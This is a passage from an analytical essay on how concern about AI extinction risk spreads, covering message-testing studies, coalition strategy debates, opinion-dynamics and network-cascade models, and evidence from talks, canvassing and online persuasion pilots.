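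This method ranks messages against one another, so it can't show whether the lowest-ranked message would persuade someone who saw it alone. Participants also only had to choose between messages, not act on them. Each theme had only three messages. One message about an AI therapist sharply lowered the average for mental health, and better wording might have helped existential risk. According to the abstract, existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but in the paper's results it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

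A British experiment came closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* (2026), the research group Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms, then measured their willingness to act. On an index where environmental harm scored 100, jobs scored 58 and human extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. The group's proposal for the trial, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, lists as a possible failure that the results might not carry over to real mobilization.

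Extinction was a weak opening in both tests, but the strongest opening differed. Jobs came first in the American test, which had no environmental theme, but well behind the environment in the British one. Seismic's focus groups suggest a reason: people cared about their jobs but saw retraining as their own responsibility and seldom thought of politics as the answer.

Trippenbach and colleagues also looked for people who would be easy to recruit. In the five-country survey, respondents placed themselves between pairs of opposing statements on fifteen questions. The researchers combined related answers into fewer scales and used a statistical model to sort people into twenty clusters. They picked five whose members were both likely to take civic action and either worried about AI or felt it threatened their jobs. The paper concentrates on two of these.

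| Segment | Estimated size in the five countries | Typical members | Main worries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tech-Positive Urbanites | 20.2 million | Educated, keen users of AI, often in mid-level technical or office jobs; more likely than average to protest | Their own jobs and financial security |
| World Guardians | 31.2 million | Somewhat older and better off, socially progressive; vote and sign petitions | AI in warfare (57%) and politics (54%), and the loss of human relationships (49%) |

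The researchers call these two groups the easiest to mobilize, which is partly true by definition, because they chose clusters of people who were already worried and politically active. The researchers do not report how either group responded to the 18 messages.

The case for starting with present harms depends most on what happens after people join. Public anger over a teenager's suicide after long conversations with a chatbot could lead to mandatory testing before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers. Trippenbach and colleagues expect such rules to help against catastrophic risks too. They call this spillover and say it is not automatic, because lawmakers might pass only an age limit for chatbots.

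*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites the UK's Online Safety Act as a precedent. The death of Molly Russell, a girl whose father blamed Instagram's recommendations, helped bring about a law with broad duties for online platforms and a regulator whose codes can expand. The law grew well beyond its trigger, but it still concerns what platforms show their users. An equally broad law on chatbots could require tests of every product the public uses but not cover a far more capable system that a company uses only internally. If spillover regularly fails to reach such systems, this strategy could succeed in most of its campaigns without much reducing extinction risk.

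### A coalition of people angry about AI

Alex McCoy, who organizes on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that the AI safety movement will never match the industry's money and influence unless it joins with groups that have power of their own. The March 2026 protest outside Anthropic's office drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly white men, some with signs that few passers-by would have understood. By then, a network of political action committees that supports the AI industry had reported raising more than $75 million. McCoy expects concerns about jobs, surveillance, children and data centres to draw people to protests, and he sees all of these as symptoms of the same problem, a small set of billionaires whom nobody holds to account.

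John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains existential risk to general audiences, said campaigners "have to take side roads to get to the destination". He wants ordinary people to raise the subject in their own communities, where their neighbours know them.

A coalition of this kind needs members who will support one another's demands. Transformer's earlier article *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found little cohesion among Hollywood writers on strike over AI, towns fighting a data centre and researchers who study superintelligence. A town that blocks a data centre has what it wanted and may stop campaigning. McCoy's plan fails if the larger groups accept help from people worried about extinction but don't support their demands when a bill is being drafted.

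### The case against a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025) that a popular movement needs a simple demand that lasts for years, while useful AI policy keeps changing. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a fixed limit on the computing power used in training, would already be stuck with an unworkable demand. Road-safety campaigners could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count the deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. Members might therefore celebrate if companies stopped releasing their most advanced models and used them only internally, though Leicht thinks this could be counterproductive.

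Leicht also fears that organizing would discredit existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from a bill. He credits this partly to opposition on the populist right that senators took to be genuine. If safety groups and their funders had organized that opposition, supporters of the ban could have called it manufactured. He thinks politicians care about five thousand activists mainly as a sign of what many more voters think, so he rejects the reply that votes count no matter who prompted them.

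Sherman also worries about taint by association, which his own career illustrates. The Center for AI Safety parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn the labs down. He said he regretted the wording.

Leicht would rather see separate groups with narrow causes, such as artists defending copyright or young people campaigning against AI-generated images of child abuse. He and Trippenbach's team agree more than their titles suggest, since both would start from present harms. But Leicht doesn't want anyone to gather the people who care about those harms into a movement for AI safety.

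Others worry that AI will become a partisan issue. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* (2026) notes that although climate campaigners appealed to everyone's interest in a habitable planet, threatened industries spent decades presenting the subject as a left-wing hobby. It argues that AI safety advocates should keep quiet about unrelated causes and cultivate allies in both parties. One commenter favoured joining the left, which already distrusts AI companies. The writer replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, and so rejects the safety movement's basic premise. An advocate commenting on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* (2025) reported that Republican staffers were open to reducing catastrophic risk but were waiting to learn the Trump administration's position.

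The most serious fear is violence. On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, a protest group. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer points out that a man who believes superintelligence will kill everyone may see arson as the lesser evil. It still concludes that the danger is a reason to organize, because a movement gives frightened people something lawful to do. It says the climate movement grew without a matching rise in attacks on oil executives. A single attack can't show whether organizing makes further attacks more or less likely.

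Caution about mass politics makes sense only if AI would otherwise remain a fairly quiet subject that experts can influence. McCoy thinks Congress will act on AI whatever safety advocates do, and that the groups that take part will shape the law. The fights over data centres and the place of AI in the 2026 midterms suggest that he is right that Congress will act. Safety advocates could then no longer keep the debate quiet by staying out of it, though Leicht's warning about reputations could still hold.

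### What the disagreement turns on

Much of this dispute is about facts that someone could check.

- **Do lawmakers who learn about the risk accept a cost to reduce it?** ControlAI is expanding into new countries. If it chose the order of its meetings by lot, an outsider could compare briefed lawmakers with those still waiting when a difficult vote came up.
- **Can people who have already heard the argument still change their minds?** If they can, officials and researchers remain worth visiting, and the next question is how many visits it takes.
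- **Do people who join over jobs or children later support measures against extinction risk?** *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* cites experiments by Hoes and Gilardi with 10,800 people in the US and UK, in which reading about existential risk did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Leicht's fear runs the other way, that immediate harms will push out existential risk, and those results do not address it.
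- **Does a campaign make AI more partisan than it would have become anyway?** Nobody can rerun a country's history without the campaign, but US states with and without one would offer a rough comparison.
- **Do people who become worried pass the worry on?** Sherman is counting on neighbours to persuade neighbours. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research from the 1940s that found voters were influenced chiefly by talking in person with opinion leaders in their own communities. A parent who signs a petition about chatbots and never mentions it adds one name, while a parent who brings it up at the school gate might add ten.

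## How an idea passes through groups of different sizes

A parent who brings up chatbots at the school gate may be talking to one other parent or to nine. The size of the group affects who speaks, whom the others listen to, and how many of them raise the subject elsewhere. Most research on group size is not about AI, and some of it is pure arithmetic, so it can show how worry about AI might spread but not how fast it is spreading.

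### Groups of five and groups of ten

In *Group Discussion as Interactive Dialogue or as Serial Monologue* (2000), Fay, Garrod and Carletta randomly assigned 150 undergraduates to ten groups of five and ten groups of ten. Each student read about a journalism student who had plagiarized his final-year thesis, then ranked 13 issues, such as the extent of the plagiarism and his reasons for cheating, by their importance to the case. The groups sat around a table and discussed the case for about 20 minutes as if they were a university committee. Afterwards the students separated and ranked the issues again, this time according to what their group had said and agreed.

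In the groups of five, students' final rankings were closest to those of the people they had exchanged the most turns with, and the person who talked most had no special influence. In the groups of ten, students' rankings were closest to those of the person who talked most, and it made no difference whom a student had talked to. The researchers adjusted for how much the students had agreed before the discussion.

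Five people can form 10 pairs, and ten people can form 45. A 20-minute discussion therefore allows two minutes per pair in a group of five and less than 30 seconds in a group of ten. In the transcripts, speakers interrupted 31% of turns in groups of five and 25% in groups of ten, and the average turn was 17 words long in the smaller groups and 22 in the larger ones.

To test whether members of the small groups had paid attention only to their own exchanges, the researchers played the recordings to 100 new people, each of whom heard one discussion of each size. These listeners had no exchanges of their own, but they still picked up the main speaker's ranking only from the groups of ten. They also agreed more with one another about what had mattered in those discussions. Fay and colleagues conclude that people in a larger group speak so that the whole room can follow, while people in a small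 group speak to whoever they are answering. A recording of a dinner conversation may therefore influence a listener less than the conversation influenced the guests.

The experiment measured what students thought their group had found important, not whether they changed their own minds. It also can't separate the effect of group size from the effect of how much time each pair has to talk. In the groups of ten, even the pairs who talked most shared only about 12 adjacent turns, close to the 10 shared by the pairs who talked least in the groups of five, so ten people who met for a whole day might behave more like five people at dinner.

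The researchers suggest using small groups to consider a range of opinions and large ones to spread a particular opinion. A campaigner who wants to learn why people doubt that AI is dangerous would then do better with four guests than with nine. With nine, she has a better chance of persuading everyone, provided that she talks the most. If a confident sceptic dominates the discussion, he may persuade the group instead.

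### Chains of conversation

Suppose a campaign directly convinces some people, called seeds. Each convinced person who talks about AI risk has k conversations with people who have not yet heard the case. Each conversation produces a new convinced talker with probability q, so each talker produces R = kq new ones on average. Epidemiologists call the equivalent quantity for a disease its reproduction number.

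If there are S seeds, they produce S × R new talkers, who produce S × R² more, and so on. When R is below 1, each round is smaller than the last, and the total is

S × (1 + R + R² + R³ + …) = S / (1 − R).

If each convinced person has ten conversations, with a 5% chance of success in each, that person convinces an average of 0.5 others (R = 0.5). If a campaign convinces 1,000 people, they convince 500 more, followed by 250, then 125, and so on. The total comes to 2,000, so these conversations add only as many people as the campaign convinced directly.

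| Chance of success per conversation (q) | R with ten conversations | Total from 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 | 1,250 |
| 5% | 0.5 | 2,000 |
| 8% | 0.8 | 5,000 |
| 9% | 0.9 | 10,000 |

If R is above 1, each round is larger than the last, and growth continues until the talkers run short of new people.

In this model, broadcast, meaning one source reaching many people at once, convinces the first people, and conversation determines how many others each of them eventually brings in. The two effects multiply. If a television interview convinces 20,000 people instead of 1,000, the total rises twentyfold. If talkers learn to explain the risk better and q goes from 5% to 8%, the total rises two and a half times. Doing both raises it fiftyfold. But the two factors may not be independent, because someone convinced by a friend over several evenings may talk about the risk more than someone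 convinced by television.

The probability q also combines two steps, because a listener has to be persuaded and then start talking. Suppose one conversation in ten persuades the listener and half of those persuaded go on to talk, which gives the 5% in the example. The 2,000 talkers have 20,000 conversations and persuade 2,000 people, but 1,000 of them never mention the subject again. If all the persuaded people talked, R would reach 1 and the chain would stop shrinking, even with the same arguments. A campaign might therefore gain more by helping people who already agree with it to speak up than by improving its arguments.

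Real chains differ from the model in ways that work in both directions. Friends share friends, so after a few rounds many of a talker's contacts have already heard the argument, which lowers the total. But people also differ in how many contacts they have, and this can help an idea spread. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, give a standard result for random networks: the tipping point is not always R = 1 but

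R = 1 / (1 + (σ/k)²),

where k is now the average number of contacts and σ is its standard deviation. If everyone has exactly ten contacts, the tipping point is 1. If the average is ten and the standard deviation is also ten, it falls to 0.5, and the chain in the example would be on the edge of taking off. The reason is that a hairdresser who talks to a hundred people is more likely than most to hear a new idea, and she can then pass it to many others. She may also have more to lose by sounding like a crank to her customers, in which case her hundred contacts won't help.

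### When people follow the majority

The chain model assumes that a talker can persuade others but can't be talked out of her own view. At a real dinner, the doubters talk too. Serge Galam, a physicist who studies opinion, includes this in his model in *Minority Opinion Spreading in Random Geometry*. He imagines a population in which everyone is for or against a reform. People meet in small random groups, everyone in a group adopts its majority view, and then they all regroup at random and repeat the process.

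Take groups of three, and let p be the share of people in favour. A group ends up in favour if all three members were already in favour, which has probability p³, or if exactly two were, which has probability 3p²(1 − p). The new share is therefore

p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³.

If support starts at 60%, it grows to 64.8% after one round of discussion, 71.6% after two, and more than 99% after six. If it starts below 50%, it shrinks in the same way. The side that starts with more people therefore always wins, and repeated discussion turns a modest majority into near-unanimity.

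Groups of four can tie. Galam gives ties to the status quo, on the grounds that people want at least a slight majority before they exchange something they know for something they don't. The reform now carries a group only if three or four members favour it, so the new share is

p⁴ + 4p³(1 − p) = 4p³ − 3p⁴.

Starting from 60%, support falls to 47.5% after one round, 27.6% after two and under 7% after three, so the majority loses even though its opponents had no better arguments. Support holds steady only when p = 4p³ − 3p⁴, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is (1 + √13)/6, or about 77%. A reform that starts below that level loses support every round until almost none is left.

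| Group size | Support a reform needs at the start |
|---|---|
| 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 4 | 77% |
| 5 | 50% |
| 6 | 65% |

Pairs are the worst case for the reform because a single doubter always produces a tie. People meet in groups of various sizes, so Galam also tried mixtures. In one mixture, a fifth of people were alone in each round, a fifth in pairs, a fifth in threes, a fifth in fours, and the rest in fives and sixes. The reform then needed 74% initial support to win. Starting from 70%, it lost its majority after six rounds and all its support after eleven.

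Whether someone can spread a new view by talking to one person at a time depends on which side wins when a group is evenly split. *Democratic Thwarting of Majority Rule in opinion dynamics* (2025) treats the tie-breaker as a prejudice that group members share but don't voice. If it always favours one side and people talk in groups of four, that side can win with initial support of just over 23%. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of the field, describes a version for fashion trends in which the new trend wins ties.

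It isn't clear which side would win ties about AI. People who see new AI models as normal may settle a tied argument by leaving the companies alone. Residents who hear that a company wants to build a data centre beside their town may see the AI industry as proposing a change, and a tie would then favour restricting it. In the model, a campaigner who changes what people see as the default could achieve more than one who wins over another tenth of them.

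Galam (2008), in *Sociophysics*, applies the same equations to organizations in which nobody changes their mind. Groups of four elect representatives, who form new groups of four and elect the next level, and ties go to the party in power. In one simulation, 69% of the 16,384 voters at the bottom supported the challengers, but four levels up the challengers had no representatives. A leader who consulted only the two levels below would have found only supporters. Worry about AI among the members of a large trade union could disappear similarly if it had to pass through branch, regional and national committees that each needed a clear majority to change policy.

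Galam calls his model "very crude". Everyone in it is equally persuasive and switches sides after being outnumbered once, and the quality of arguments has no effect. Some real people never change their minds, but Galam expects that including them would only keep the winning side from reaching 100%. Other versions, such as the one in *Ratio-Dependent Contrarian Activation in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), add contrarians, people who go against their group.

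His evidence is also thin. He points to the 1992 French referendum on the Maastricht treaty, which passed by a much smaller margin than people expected, and to Ireland's later rejection of the Nice treaty. In his 2008 review, he claims several successful predictions, including the French vote against the European constitution in 2005. A fair test would also count the referendums in which support for change grew as people discussed it.

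For a new idea, the model's most important omission is lasting neighbours. *Neighborhood models of minority opinion spreading* points out that Galam's groups have no location, so people meet at random. If 5% of a population worried about AI and everyone met this way in groups of three, fewer than 1% would still worry after one round. The people who worried about AI in 2000 instead wrote to one another on a mailing list, where they were often in the majority.

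### When one conversation isn't enough

In the chain model, each conversation has an independent chance of success, much as each contact with a sick person carries its own chance of infection. Sociologists call this simple contagion. In complex contagion, someone adopts an idea or behaviour only after reinforcement from several contacts. Goel, Watts and Goldstein note in *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* that the sociologist Mark Granovetter and others favoured complex contagion models for costly decisions in particular. In these models, a person acts only once some critical number of others have acted.

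A single video is enough for someone to hear that AI might be dangerous. But people may want company before they tell colleagues that AI could kill everyone, which risks ridicule, or join a protest, which takes time.

Suppose Denise, the pharmacist whose nephew sent her a video, will bring up AI risk with customers only after two people she knows have brought it up with her. If ten people who already talk about it live in her town, they may persuade several others to speak up, and those others then count towards someone else's threshold. If the ten are scattered across ten towns, they may not be enough to get anyone like Denise to speak up.

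Damon Centola, a sociologist, tested this idea in an experiment published in *Science* in 2010. He placed 1,528 people in online health communities and gave each of them several anonymous "health buddies". In some communities, people's buddies were also connected to one another, forming clusters, while in others the connections were random. Whenever someone joined a particular health forum, their buddies received a message about it.

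An average of about 54% of people joined the health website in the clustered networks and 38% in the random ones, and joining spread faster in the clustered networks. A disease should spread better in the random networks, since their connections reach new people sooner. People in clusters were more likely to hear from several buddies, and the repeated messages made them more likely to join. Friendship can't explain the result because the buddies were strangers. Registering on a website is easy, however, so the experiment does not show how many contacts it takes to get someone to attend a protest.

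*Network Effects and Personal Influences* found a similar pattern among members of a real online social network. People were more likely to adopt when more of their contacts had, and more likely still when those contacts were connected to one another. But friends tend to have similar tastes, so they might have adopted anyway. Centola ruled out that explanation in his experiment by using random assignment.

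In 2018 Centola and colleagues published another experiment, in which groups of about 20 to 30 people agreed on a name for a face in a photograph. They earned money when they gave the same name as a partner. The researchers then added people who were told to insist on a different name. Once these people made up about a quarter of a group, the rest tended to switch to the new name.

A quarter is far below the 77% in Galam's model, even though the new name also had to replace an established one. One difference is that the people who wanted change in the experiment never gave way. That suggests a stubborn minority can matter more than Galam expected, at least when all its members are on the same side. The result doesn't make 25% a target for AI campaigners, because a name for a face can't be true or false, and nobody in the experiment had money at stake in the old name beyond the payment for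 matching.

The two kinds of contagion call for different campaign plans. A campaign can spread its effort widely if the aim is only for people to hear of AI risk. If the aim is to get them to do something awkward or demanding, it may do better to concentrate on one union branch, one congregation or one congressional district until members can see others acting. But people in a tight cluster mostly talk to one another, so a view can become normal in a few Berkeley group houses while remaining strange everywhere else. Spreading it further takes someone with friends both inside and outside the cluster.

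### How much of online popularity comes from long chains

Researchers can trace in detail how something spreads from person to person online, which is nearly impossible for spoken conversation. Goel and colleagues followed seven online products and types of content, including news stories and videos on Twitter, a game and a paid telephone service. They counted only people who did something, such as posting a link or buying credit, and traced each one back to a "seed", a person who had acted independently.

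In every case, at least 73% of seeds had no followers. The seeds and people one step away from them accounted for 94% to 99% of all adoptions. The average cascade contained 1.1 to 1.4 people, including the seed. By the chain formula, that implies an R of only about 0.1 to 0.3.

One of the seven was an online campaign that Yahoo started in 2010. People described their kind acts on a website, which encouraged them to bring in others. Each visitor received a personal link, so the researchers could follow the chain through email, blogs and other sites. About 59,000 people took part, but 89% of the cascades contained only one person. Goel and colleagues conclude that plans to start a "social epidemic" are probably unrealistic. They recommend trying to get each seed to pass the message on slightly more often. In the chain model, that means raising R from, say, 0.2 to 0.3, without expecting it to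 reach 1.

Some chains are unusually long. One internet chain letter passed through hundreds of generations over more than ten years. Some surveys that pay participants to recruit the next participants also produce long chains, which usually stop only when the organizers end them. People will keep a chain going if they have a strong enough reason to.

Large cascades, though rare, might still matter more than all the small ones. To find out, Goel and colleagues (2015) examined about a billion cascades on Twitter from July 2011 to June 2012. The average size was 1.3 people, and only about one in 4,000 cascades reached 100 people, which still left 219,855 large cascades to study.

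The researchers measured the shape of each cascade by its structural virality, the average number of steps between any two people in it. If a thousand people all repost a singer's video directly from her account, any two of them are two steps apart, because each is one step from the singer, and the score is close to 2. If the video passes from friend to friend through many rounds of reposting, the score is much higher.

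The median score for pictures and videos stayed below 3, even among cascades of 10,000 or more reposts. Most of these became popular because an account with a huge following shared them. News stories scored about 3 in cascades of 100 people and less than 8 in the largest. Petitions scored between 7 and 8 at every size, which corresponds to a branching tree three or four generations deep. Goel and colleagues suspect that petitions depend more on ordinary users because few large accounts share them. Individual cascades varied a great deal. In a sample of cascades of 100 to 1,000 people, the highest score was 34.

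Studies of other data mostly agree. *Branching process descriptions of information cascades on Twitter* (2020) fitted versions of the chain model to two sets of cascades and found expected average depths of about 0.9 and 1.2 steps from the original post. According to *A Survey of Information Cascade Analysis* (2020), the median score for posts on Weibo, a Chinese social network, rose only from about 2.0 to 2.3 as cascades grew towards 3,000 people. Cascades of scientific papers scored about 3.8, higher as one might expect when people build on earlier written work.

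*Finding polarised communities and tracking information diffusion on Twitter* (2023) covers Ireland's abortion referendum, which is closer to a political campaign. It reports a median score of 1.33 and describes most of the cascades as broadcasts. But any cascade of three people scores 1.33, whatever its shape, so the median mainly shows that most cascades were tiny.

These studies trace posts, which people can share without believing them. They also miss viewers who say nothing online but bring the subject up at dinner. In 2011, Twitter users mostly saw posts from accounts they followed, whereas apps such as TikTok now show people videos by strangers. That probably makes popular videos even more like broadcasts, since an app can deliver a video to a million people without any of them passing it on. A million views on a video about AI risk is therefore poor evidence that people are persuading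 one another, because the most likely explanation is that one large account or a recommendation algorithm showed it to them.

### What a public gathering adds

A video can reach far more people than a hall can hold, but its viewers can't see one another watching. Suppose 60 of a company's 100 engineers watch the same video about AI risk at home and find it convincing. Each would sign a public letter if she expected at least 30 colleagues to sign too. None of them knows what the others thought, so nobody signs.

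Now suppose someone shows the video at a staff meeting and asks who found it convincing, and 60 people raise their hands. Each of them learns that many colleagues agree with her, and she can see that the others have learned it too. If she had read the number in a confidential report, she might still worry that her colleagues hadn't seen the report and would hold back. The show of hands removes that worry by creating common knowledge. The video has convinced the same 60 people in both cases, but they can act on it only in the meeting.

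The political scientist Michael Chwe made a general version of this argument in his 2001 book *Rational Ritual*. He argued that public ceremonies help people act together because everyone present can see that the others are taking part. He extended the point to Super Bowl advertisements, whose viewers know that millions of others are watching. A social media feed gives weaker assurance because, even if it displays a count of views, a user can't tell whether her own colleagues or neighbours are among the viewers.

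Common knowledge also requires people to agree roughly on what they heard. Listeners in the experiment by Fay and colleagues agreed more about ten-person discussions than about five-person ones. A speaker who addresses the whole room may therefore leave a more uniform impression than a dozen separate chats would, although the experiment did not test whether anyone then acted together.

A gathering can also backfire. If only four employees raise their hands, they and their employer learn that almost no one else there agrees. When a lecture audience stays silent, people know only that everyone heard the speaker. They need applause, questions or a vote to see that others agreed.

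This can also happen when people are in different buildings. A video call on which staff can see one another's raised hands would work much like the meeting, and the organizers of the 2023 extinction statement used a list of names for the same purpose. To measure how much the setting matters, researchers could show the same talk to some employees together and to others alone, then ask all of them to sign a public letter. If equal numbers in both groups found the talk convincing but more of those who watched together signed, common knowledge would be a plausible explanation.

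### How people talk about AI

The best direct evidence on whether conversation changes views of AI dates from before ChatGPT. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022), in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that autumn. They asked how often people talked about new kinds of technology with family, friends or co-workers, and the average answer was close to "a few times a month". The question covered new technology in general, so people must have talked about AI less often.

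Respondents also described what first came to mind when they thought of AI. About 13% mentioned some kind of threat, such as surveillance or job losses, 11% mentioned science fiction and 9% mentioned benefits. Only 56 people, about 3%, said that AI might take over or end the world. News coverage was more positive than these answers. Of 114 news stories from those months, 55% presented AI as progress and 33% as a danger. People who watched more science fiction were no more likely to describe AI as a threat. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention threats and also more likely to mention benefits.

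In March, people who talked more about technology were slightly more supportive of AI. Talking may have made them more supportive, or people who already supported AI may have talked more. The second round of interviews helps separate these explanations because it shows whose views changed. After Brewer and colleagues controlled for people's views in March, how much people talked about technology did not predict their views in the autumn.

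That overall result concealed differences between groups. On a scale from 0 (strong opposition to AI) to 4 (strong support), the researchers' model predicted these scores for the autumn:

| | Never talk about technology | Regularly talk about technology |
|---|---|---|
| Follow technology news most closely | 2.36 | 2.70 |
| Watch the most science fiction | 2.65 | 1.77 |

Talking about AI was associated with more support for it among people who followed the news and less support among science fiction fans. The researchers suggest that the news followers drew mostly on favourable news stories in their conversations, while the science fiction fans drew on menacing film robots. If they are right, conversation strengthens the impressions people already have from the media, and more talk about AI would spread worry only among people who had already read or watched something worrying about it.

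This finding is tentative. The combinations of talk, news and science fiction together explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences in people's views. More than a third of the original sample did not take part in the autumn. The survey measured support for developing AI, and someone can support AI research while worrying about extinction. News coverage of AI has changed a great deal since 2020, so the same conversations might now push people who follow it in the opposite direction.

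Brewer and colleagues did not ask people where they had first heard that AI might be dangerous. Researchers could ask this of people who now worry about AI, and ask separately what convinced them, since a headline may introduce an idea that a friend later makes believable. They could also ask how many people each respondent had raised the subject with in the past month, and whether any of those people had become worried and begun raising it themselves. The answers would give rough values for k and q, but memory would distort them, because someone may remember the friend and forget the headline. Interviewing the same people several times, as Brewer and colleagues did, would catch more of these changes as they happened.

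## What one encounter does to a person's view

Whether worry about AI spreads through conversation depends on how often a single conversation changes the listener's mind. Researchers measure this change by comparing listeners with similar people who did not have the conversation, and they call the difference a persuasion effect. Persistence is the share of the effect that remains weeks or months later. Studies of in-person talk about AI risk have not yet measured either well, so the best evidence comes from experiments on other topics, including immigration, transgender rights, elections and charity.

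### The Harvard book event

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares present the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using objections he had collected from colleagues and from people in AI safety. One objection was that language models learn from human data and so may be better able to understand human goals than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for the last 13 minutes.

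Audience members answered an anonymous survey before and after the event. The main question was how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, assuming AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, such as 20–40% or 40–60%. Kestin and Soares collected 129 surveys beforehand and 113 afterwards, and 89 people completed both.

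The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, with each answer counted as the midpoint of its range. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change. The median rose from 50% to 70%, which overstates the change because 70% is the next midpoint above 50%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing extinction risk from AI should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

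People who knew less about the subject moved more.

| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The 60% in the top row is nine people, and the 20% in the bottom row is two. Kestin and Soares suggest that the objection about language models may have meant more to experts, but two people are too few to support any explanation. The survey asked about earlier exposure only after the event. Listeners who were surprised by the talk might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, which alone would produce some of this pattern.

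The study had no control group, so some of the movement could be ordinary inconsistency in people's answers. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, a poll of about 570 Americans, shows how much inconsistency to expect. In its main round, people estimated the chance that advanced AI would lead to extinction or disempowerment, read one short argument and estimated again. About 20% moved up and 15% moved down, and the average rose by about 1.3%. One of the arguments was a decoy, consisting only of the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production, and two of the ten real arguments did worse than the decoy at moving people upward.

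Inconsistency should move estimates in both directions, however, and at Harvard 29 people went up and six went down. The evening probably influenced them, perhaps through the arguments or perhaps because they felt they ought to report more worry after an hour with a worried speaker. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this pressure and note that anonymity reduces it without removing it. They also found that people whose estimates rose tended to become more confident, which they read as a sign of real changes in belief. But someone swayed by a good speaker would feel more confident too. Soares was the speaker and Kestin the moderator, so the people interpreting the results also had the most reason to think the event had gone well.

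The audience was also unusual, since 93% agreed with the global-priority statement before Soares spoke, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Another 40 people filled in only the first survey, and some of them may have left early because the talk did not impress them. At most, the study supports the conclusion that an hour of argument shifted the views of some already interested people that evening, with the largest shifts among the newcomers.

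### A canvasser in New York

In spring 2026, a volunteer campaigned for Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who supported AI safety regulation. The volunteer, who had canvassed for about 160 hours since 2020, reported in *Voters are surprisingly open to talking about AI risk* that no issue had ever worked so well. Canvassers usually have to connect their candidate to whatever the voter already cares about, but this time about 90% of voters stayed for the full conversation on the volunteer's subject and in the volunteer's terms.

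The volunteer counted four to eight persuasive conversations an hour. A conversation qualified if the voter took a leaflet or left a name and zip code, and if the volunteer guessed that the voter had become at least 15% more likely to vote for Bores. Nobody checked those guesses against votes. The 90% figure also seems to come from about five shifts in one district and to describe people who had already stopped to look at a flyer. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that Bores lost the primary in June, though a candidate can lose even when his canvassers do well.

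Commenters questioned what the voters had agreed to. One argued that most dislike of AI is about its use by large companies, governments and employers. Ordinary people don't control any of these, the commenter said, so a voter who agrees that "we" could lose control of AI may mean that her employer already controls it. The commenter thought the idea of a machine taking over the world was too strange to occur to most people unless they were talking about a film. Another commenter compared the volunteer to a UFO enthusiast who hears that astronomers worry about "the UFO problem" and concludes that they believe in alien spaceships.

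The volunteer replied that voters did not need to accept any probability of extinction. A year earlier, the volunteer would have expected them to call AI a bubble or a program that predicts words, but said they now agreed that the companies did not understand their own systems and were moving too fast. The volunteer compared this alliance to UFO enthusiasts and astronomers, who can both campaign for better telescopes. But the volunteer conceded that the alliance might not survive a serious demand to stop AI development, because a full stop would now cause a recession and divide people worried about jobs from people worried about extinction.

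The volunteer's answer is good enough to win a vote. It is weaker if the aim is for voters to pass on a worry about extinction, since a voter who heard a complaint about employers will pass that on instead. Another commenter reported that ordinary people asked both whether AI would take their jobs and whether it would take over the world, but took the first question more seriously. Canvassers could learn more by asking each voter what losing control of AI would look like and writing down the answer before offering their own.

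### An article and a chatbot

Online pilots have produced much larger numbers than the Harvard event. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson gave each of 100 Americans one of four short texts: a summary of expert concern, an explanation of how AI systems pursue goals too literally, an analogy about a child who must hire someone to run a trillion-dollar company, or a story in which people gradually lose control of AI. Reading the text and answering two questions took about three minutes on average. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks and 81% more supportive of federal regulation.

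Wilson took this as confirmation that public views are easy to influence, but his study's design made any other result unlikely. He asked people only after the reading whether it had affected them, without recording their views beforehand. The possible answers were three degrees of "more concerned", one "no change" and one "less concerned". No comparison group read an unrelated text, and 20 of the 100 participants were his friends and relatives. When AI Impacts asked people for an estimate before and after a short argument, only one in five raised theirs.

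The two studies' results also differ on content. In Wilson's pilot, the summary of expert concern came second of four texts, behind a story about gradual loss of control, although the differences among the four were small enough to be chance. In the AI Impacts poll, the argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter on the poll suggested that the argument may have reassured people, because it gave 5% as an example of what experts believe and the average respondent had started at 24%.

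Mikhail Samin (2025), in *We've automated x-risk-pilling people*, described a chatbot that tries to convince people of existential risk. He had been doing this in person for some time, with everyone from Uber drivers to parliamentary staff. He listened to each person's questions to find out what information they were missing, and then supplied it. The chatbot tries to do the same, and after a reply it asks how helpful that was, on a scale from "Not at all" to "Completely changed my mind".

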